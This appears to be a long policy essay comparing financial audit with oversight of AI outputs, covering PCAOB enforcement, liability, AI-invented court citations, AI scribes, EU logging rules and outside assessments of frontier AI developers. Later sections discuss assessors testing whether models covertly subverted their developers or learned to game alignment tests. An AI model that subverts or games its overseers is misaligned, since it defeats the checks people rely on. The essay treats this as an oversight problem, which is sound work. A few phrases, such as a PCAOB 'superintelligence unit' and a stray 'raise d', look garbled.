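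Penalties have also fallen. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, compared with 51 the year before, and total fines halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Brattle's *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors* (2026) attributes the lower fines for firms to the absence of very large settlements. In 2024, a single case over exam cheating at KPMG's Dutch firm brought in $25 million. The halving of total fines is weak evidence that the typical careless auditor now pays less, although the drop in cases suggests that fewer auditors are being penalized.

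The decline continued in early 2026. When the law firm King & Spalding published *The SEC’s New SOX Group*, the PCAOB had announced no enforcement cases under its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and its enforcement staff had shrunk. The firm expected a new SEC team to take over much of the work. The SEC was recruiting that team after cutting the PCAOB's budget, according to Accounting Today's *SEC targets auditing 'bad actors' with new enforcement team*. In August, the SEC also set up a unit for accounting fraud and auditor misconduct, according to Cohn's *SEC creates accounting unit in Enforcement* (2026).

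*PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the PCAOB split its enforcement division into five specialist units in November. The superintelligence unit will assess the risks of using AI in audits of public companies and also support its appropriate use, an unusual task for enforcement staff. The other four cover fraud risks, the largest firms, smaller firms and foreign firms. A specialist unit could raise d, because its investigators would know to ask for the prompts and output that an audit team didn't save. But the reorganisation doesn't replace the staff who left, and the unit is too new to have a track record.

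In the UK, the FRC inspects the largest firms every year and can impose much larger fines than the PCAOB typically does. Its largest fine in an audit case is the £21 million it imposed on KPMG in 2023 for its audits of Carillion, a construction company that collapsed in 2018. Carillion's liquidators separately sued KPMG for £1.3 billion and settled for an undisclosed amount. But the fine came more than five years after the collapse, and a skipped check seldom leads to a collapse.

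### How American inspections may change

Logothetis calls inspection reform the PCAOB's top priority and said in April that it could lead the board to inspect more individual audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* reports that in June he proposed putting less weight on "a handful of audits in isolation", because firms' systems determine the quality of their audits. This approach could work well for AI tools. If 200 audit teams use the same faulty prompt, an inspector who reads the tool's certification tests may find the fault faster than one who reads ten audit files.

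In July and August, PCAOB staff discussed possible designs with a council of outside advisers. The PCAOB (2026) published the materials but emphasised that its board had not approved them. In the slides, staff suggest rating each firm's risk using factors such as its use of AI, private equity ownership and whether its audit fees are sufficient. Inspectors would also test a set of key controls at every firm, probably including controls over AI.

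The rating would affect how many audits inspectors review. They would inspect 10 to 25 audits in the traditional way at a large firm with lower risks, and 25 to 60 at one with higher risks. They would then add audits that raise particular concerns, and others to test the key controls. The slides don't give numbers for these additions, so total coverage could rise or fall. With few additions, each audit at a lower-risk firm with 1,000 listed clients would have a 1% to 2.5% chance of being inspected. In the model, skipping the check is profitable at those rates, even with good records.

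The staff would also replace the current categories of findings with a severity scale. An "audit failure" would mean that the auditor had too little evidence or might not be independent of the client. Minor documentation problems would no longer appear in the report if the file as a whole supported the opinion. This would reduce the incentive to produce paperwork for its own sake.

Faults in a firm's quality system, which could include a badly tested AI tool, would still be private at first. By law, the PCAOB can publish them only if the firm doesn't fix them within 12 months. In the staff's example, inspectors examine audits of 2024 accounts during 2025, report in March 2026 and give the firm until March 2027 to fix any faults. The PCAOB has historically taken between four months and three years after that deadline to decide whether the firm did enough. The public might therefore not learn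 of a faulty AI tool until 2030, by which time the firm would probably have stopped using it. The staff want to cut the time the PCAOB takes to decide to between four and nine months.

AI could also make inspections cheaper. One long-term option in the slides is for AI to check the files first, with people following up and making the final decision. But about 90% of the inspection data is unstructured, mostly in Word and Excel files. A group of technology experts that advised the PCAOB recommended a standard format for audit documentation, which would let software search every file for missing reviews. That would raise q for omissions to nearly 100%. It would help less with faked reviews, because the software would count them as completed.

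### Who pays when AI output is wrong

An AI system can't be sued or fined, so people and companies bear the losses from its errors. Suppose a supplier updates its model, and a manufacturer's contract tool starts missing clauses that let customers reject goods. The manufacturer then overstates its revenue by £3 million, and its auditor, who uses the same model, misses the clauses too.

The company is the first to be held responsible for an AI error in its accounts, because the law treats the error as an ordinary misstatement. Its directors or officers may also be liable.

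The auditor is responsible for its own opinion. In the UK, the House of Lords ruled in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990) that an auditor generally owes a duty of care to the company and its shareholders as a group, but not to individual investors who buy shares. The company could therefore sue the auditor for negligence, but someone who bought shares because of the false revenue figure usually couldn't.

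American investors have more options. If the accounts were part of a public offering, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue the auditor without proving negligence. The auditor can escape liability by proving that it made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the accounts were right. Outside such offerings, investors usually have to prove intent or recklessness.

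A record of a specialist reworking the AI's answer would support the auditor's defence under section 11, while a log showing that a manager approved 200 AI outputs in 40 seconds could help investors prove recklessness. Records therefore help firms that check the AI's work, but because they can be used against firms that don't, a careless firm has a reason to keep as few as the standards allow.

The software supplier will probably pay little. Business software contracts usually cap the supplier's liability, often at around a year's fees. If the tool costs £100,000 a year and the auditor settles a claim for £3 million, the auditor might recover 3% of the settlement. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers harm to people, their property and their data, not purely financial losses such as a fall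 in a share price.

A good argument for leaving most of the loss with the auditor is that the auditor chooses how far to rely on the tool and can pay someone to check it. But the supplier, who knows most about updates to the tool, then has little reason to warn anyone about them. A large audit firm may be able to negotiate a contract that requires advance notice of updates and access to old versions, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Insurance also weakens the auditor's incentive to be careful, unless insurers charge careless firms more.

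### Rules made through inspection findings

Auditing standards don't specify how accurate an AI tool has to be, so inspectors decide case by case whether a firm did enough. Some auditors complain that this amounts to making rules through inspections. A new PCAOB standard needs public consultation and the SEC's approval, but an inspector's objection needs neither. A firm may still change its method on every audit to avoid a repeat objection. Because inspection details are confidential, other firms may never learn of the new expectation.

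The 2025 speech describes a hypothetical audit firm that uses AI to test every entry in a company's books instead of a sample. Inspectors have no clear standard for such tests and demand so much detail about the model that the firm goes back to sampling, which it considers safer. The board member thinks this leaves investors worse off.

This could happen, but the speech doesn't identify a firm that has done it. Testing every entry isn't always better than sampling. An inspector who asks how often the model misses errors is asking for the most important fact about the test. The complaint is fairer when inspectors ask for something of little use, such as an explanation of a model's internal calculations after the auditor has independently confirmed its answers.

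Someone also has to work out what general principles require in specific situations. Courts do this by deciding cases and publishing their reasons, which later courts can follow or reject. By contrast, PCAOB inspection reports describe deficiencies without naming the audited company, and they rarely include enough detail about a tool for another firm to learn from.

Firms can also ask PCAOB staff how to apply a standard, through a consultation process that the PCAOB (2026) launched on 25 June 2026. The staff give informal views and don't plan to publish the requests, though they may publish guidance on common questions. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) notes that the staff don't guarantee a substantive answer and won't respond about an issue in an ongoing inspection. A firm can therefore ask about a lease-reading tool before using it, but not once an inspector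 has objected to it. Private answers could also create the same problem as private findings, because a firm's competitors wouldn't know what the staff had told it.

Formal rules on AI are some way off. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting* describes the PCAOB's request in March for comments on its priorities, including how it should use AI to protect investors. In May its new leaders dropped every pending project they had inherited except the one on technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). In June the PCAOB held its first public consultation on its agenda for standards and research.

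The PCAOB's autumn agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, has no project to write a standard on AI. It lists a research project on how auditors and companies use new technology, which could lead to a standard, staff guidance or just more research. The staff also plan to issue guidance on companies' and auditors' use of AI but have given no date. A separate project on fraud may cover new technology. Another research project is on which measures of audit quality would be useful to audit committees and investors, after the PCAOB withdrew its earlier rules on such measures.

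Guidance would address much of the complaint if its examples, unlike the FRC's, included error rates. The PCAOB could draw such examples from its inspections and consultations after removing anything that identifies the firm or its client.

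## What financial auditing shows about governing AI outputs

Lawyers, doctors, researchers and government advisers also use AI to write documents that other people rely on. An auditor who tests a revenue figure can count on seven things that these fields may lack. The table compares court filings and medical notes.

| What auditing relies on | Court filings | Medical notes |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed reporting framework | Mostly: a cited case must exist and support the point | Partly: billing has coding rules, but two good doctors may write quite different notes |
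| Outside facts to check against | Yes: published judgments | Weak: often nobody keeps a recording of the consultation |
| A materiality threshold | No: a single invented case can bring a penalty | No agreed threshold |
| A named person who signs | Yes: the lawyer, or a party without one | Yes: usually the clinician |
| Retained records | The filing, but not necessarily the prompts | The note, but often not the recording |
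| Inspection | No routine inspection, but the opponent and the judge read the filing | Limited: insurers check some notes, mainly for billing |
| Liability | Yes: fines, costs and professional discipline | Yes: negligence claims and professional discipline |

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Suppose a patient says she has stopped taking her blood thinner, but the draft says she takes it daily. A doctor who signs the note after 25 appointments may have only memory to check it against. A recording would settle the matter, but in 2024 the Associated Press reported that Nabla, which makes a popular scribe, deleted its recordings for data safety reasons. The same year, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper, the speech recognition model Nabla had built on, invented text in about 1% of the audio clips they tested. Newer models surely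 do better, but a hospital can't measure the improvement on its own patients unless it keeps some recordings.

In research, the sources are public, but few people have a reason to look them up. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, reported in January 2026 that it had found about 100 invented citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers it scanned from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Expert reviewers had read and accepted all of these papers. Reviewers are volunteers who mostly judge the ideas, and looking up every reference doesn't help much with that.

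Government advice gets this kind of outside check only if someone publishes it, as the Australian department did with Deloitte's report, so a private briefing to a minister doesn't get one.

### Invented citations in court

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that its legal claims have a proper basis in law, as far as the lawyer can tell after a reasonable inquiry. Like the certification that American chief executives sign, the rule doesn't mention AI and applies no matter what software wrote the text. Some judges also require lawyers to disclose AI use or to certify that they checked its output. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed such a certificate in 2023 and dropped it in 2024. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration when a filing contains AI-generated content.

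Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had more than 500 cases by November 2025 and was growing by several a day, so the total is now much higher. Many of the cases involve people without a lawyer. The database doesn't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write.

Penalties have become more severe since the $5,000 fine in New York in 2023. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them, reasoning that fines weren't deterring people. In a London lawsuit that year, 18 of the 45 cases cited in a claimant's documents didn't exist. The solicitor had relied on research the client did with AI tools, which reversed the usual order of checking. The High Court referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator and warned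 that lawyers who cite invented cases could face contempt proceedings.

Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check a filing, but they may still miss invented quotations or cases. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were invented. The court refused to make him pay the other side's legal costs, partly because opposing counsel hadn't told the court about the fake quotations. In Georgia, a trial judge in a divorce case signed an order that relied on two invented cases. A lawyer for the winning side had apparently drafted the order, and the error came out only on appeal.

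A lawyer can expect to lose money by skipping a citation check, whereas an audit firm might be tempted to skip a £40,000 check to save money. Suppose a lawyer cites 25 cases and takes two minutes to look up each one. At $400 an hour, the check costs about $330. If there is a 70% chance that someone notices an invented case, and the penalty is $10,000, skipping the check costs $7,000 on average. Lawyers who skip it are probably not weighing these costs. They may not know that the AI tool invents cases, or may assume that a colleague has checked.

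If so, automating the check will help more than larger fines. Court filing software could look up every citation and reject a filing that cites a case it can't find. This would not catch a citation to a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point, which takes a person or a good model longer to check. Court records therefore probably undercount that kind of error.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

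The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk uses of AI such as sorting job applications and scoring people's creditworthiness. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act lists the required contents in detail only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that find a face in a crowd. Logs for these systems must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

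The logging duty was due to apply from August 2026. Lawmakers postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery and medical devices.

Developers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, compared with seven years for an American audit file. If a bank kept its logs for only six months, it would no longer have the record of a loan it refused in January when the applicant complained in September. The bank could keep its logs longer, and other laws may require it to.

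The Act's list of high-risk uses covers tools that help judges interpret the law, but not tools that help lawyers write briefs. An AI scribe usually counts as high-risk only if it is legally a medical device that needs outside approval. Most of the documents in the examples above therefore fall outside the logging duty, even though a false one can make someone lose a court case or harm a patient.

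### Proposals to audit AI developers

Outsiders have begun to examine the claims that AI developers make about the safety of their advanced models, and some researchers want these examinations to work more like financial audits. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an outsider check whether a developer followed its own published safety policy. This resembles checking a company's accounts against accounting rules, except that the developer writes the safety policy itself.

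Accountants already grade assurance. An audit gives reasonable assurance, while a cheaper review gives limited assurance, which means the accountant reports only that nothing suggested a material misstatement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a more complex scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, an assessor examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, assessors check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The levels would let readers tell a six-week visit from a thorough audit, but they don't indicate how likely the assessor is to miss something.

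An auditor also needs specific claims to test. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. The claim should name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing an activity's risks adequately.

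The evaluation group Apollo Research will assess several claims at OpenAI, including that models have not attempted subversion (covertly working against the developer's intentions) during internal use. This is similar to the claim in a financial audit that recorded sales really happened, because an assessor can search the logs for counterexamples. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo will also assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert. No log contains the answer to that question, so assessing it is more like estimating goodwill.

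### Who chooses, pays and redacts

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began a new arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". Five days later METR published a review, written under earlier terms, of one section of Anthropic's risk report. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. The table uses Transluce's terms as the OpenAI example.

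| | Audit of a US listed company | METR at Anthropic, new terms | Transluce at OpenAI | METR's October review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The company's audit committee | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The company | METR's donors | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing and workspace | METR's donors |
| What can the assessor see? | What it needs for an opinion on the accounts | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Selected models, tests and documents | Anthropic's internal risk report |
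| Who can redact? | Nobody can edit the opinion, but the evidence stays private | Anthropic, within set categories; no veto | OpenAI, for non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Anthropic could redact or veto, and did neither |
| Who inspects the assessor? | The PCAOB | No regulator | No regulator | No regulator |

The assessors are freer than auditors in one respect, because the company they examine doesn't pay them a fee. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR is funded by donations. But an assessor depends on access much as an auditor depends on fees. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so losing access to one of them could hurt METR more than losing one client hurts an audit firm with hundreds.

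Personal ties are another concern. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that these staff would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's reports, but the arrangement is still voluntary.

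Companies can dismiss financial auditors too, but an American listed company must announce the dismissal within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. The former auditor then writes a public letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. AI developers seem to have no equivalent duty. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a company could withdraw without the public finding out. A similar disclosure rule for AI developers would be easy to adopt and wouldn't require knowing how to measure AI risk.

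Redaction matters more in AI assessments than financial auditing might suggest. Under the new terms, Anthropic can require METR to remove material including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may publicly call a redaction unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal the content. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers.

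Investors see even less of the evidence behind an audit opinion, but they know which accounting rules the auditor applied and what the opinion's standard wording means. A reader of an AI assessment has no such framework, so a conclusion given without evidence is less useful to them.

The OpenAI pilots are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project whose access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under a further condition quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo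 can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Part of that condition would make sense to an auditor, since an employee's remark is weak evidence until something else supports it. But an auditor doesn't need the company's permission to act on a tip. If an engineer tells Apollo that a test was rigged and no document proves it, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

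OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is a fair defence of starting small, but it doesn't explain why the company promised more two months earlier.

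Goodfire's role is further from an audit. Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be useful, but an auditor who helped build a client's accounting system could not then audit the results.

### Does the analogy hold?

The best argument against copying financial audit is that nobody knows how to measure the AI risks that matter. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for telling whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR, considers the companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly.

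In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A financial auditor who thought the accounts were probably right but lacked the evidence would have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Investors would know at once that something was wrong, whereas a headline about the review could accurately report that METR agreed with Anthropic.

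Thresholds for AI risk are also less clear than those in auditing. An auditor with a £2 million threshold knows that a £4 million error exceeds it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If a company and an assessor with access to its data can't settle whether models have crossed a threshold, that threshold can't yet serve the purpose that materiality serves in an audit.

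Cotra proposes producing and publishing much more evidence before trying to certify anything. Other scientists could then judge both the evidence and the assessors, which would partly make up for the lack of an inspector. The plan's weakness is that the companies control the redactions, and METR's November report shows how much of the evidence they may remove.

Supporters of the analogy can reply that financial auditing began without settled methods too. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, did not exist. Its auditors had not inspected the stock in the warehouses or written to customers to confirm their debts, because normal practice didn't require it. The profession made both steps standard the next year. That history supports investigating AI failures in public and turning the lessons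 into rules, although learning from failures is less reassuring if the first serious one could be a catastrophe.

Another objection is that financial auditing can fail even under favorable conditions. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in bank accounts turned out not to exist. Bank balances are among the easiest items in a set of accounts to confirm, yet the auditor, EY, reportedly relied for several years on documents from a trustee instead of asking the bank directly. Germany's audit regulator later fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits for listed companies and other public-interest clients.

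Wirecard is a reason to copy auditing's methods but not its incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles when the true figure was 59%. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested different incentives by randomly assigning some factories to a system in which someone other than the factory chose the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

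The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. AI developers could already let an outside party choose their assessors and pay them from a central fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because two teams assessing whether a model would undermine its developers may not agree on what to measure, whereas a second team can put a probe in the same chimney.
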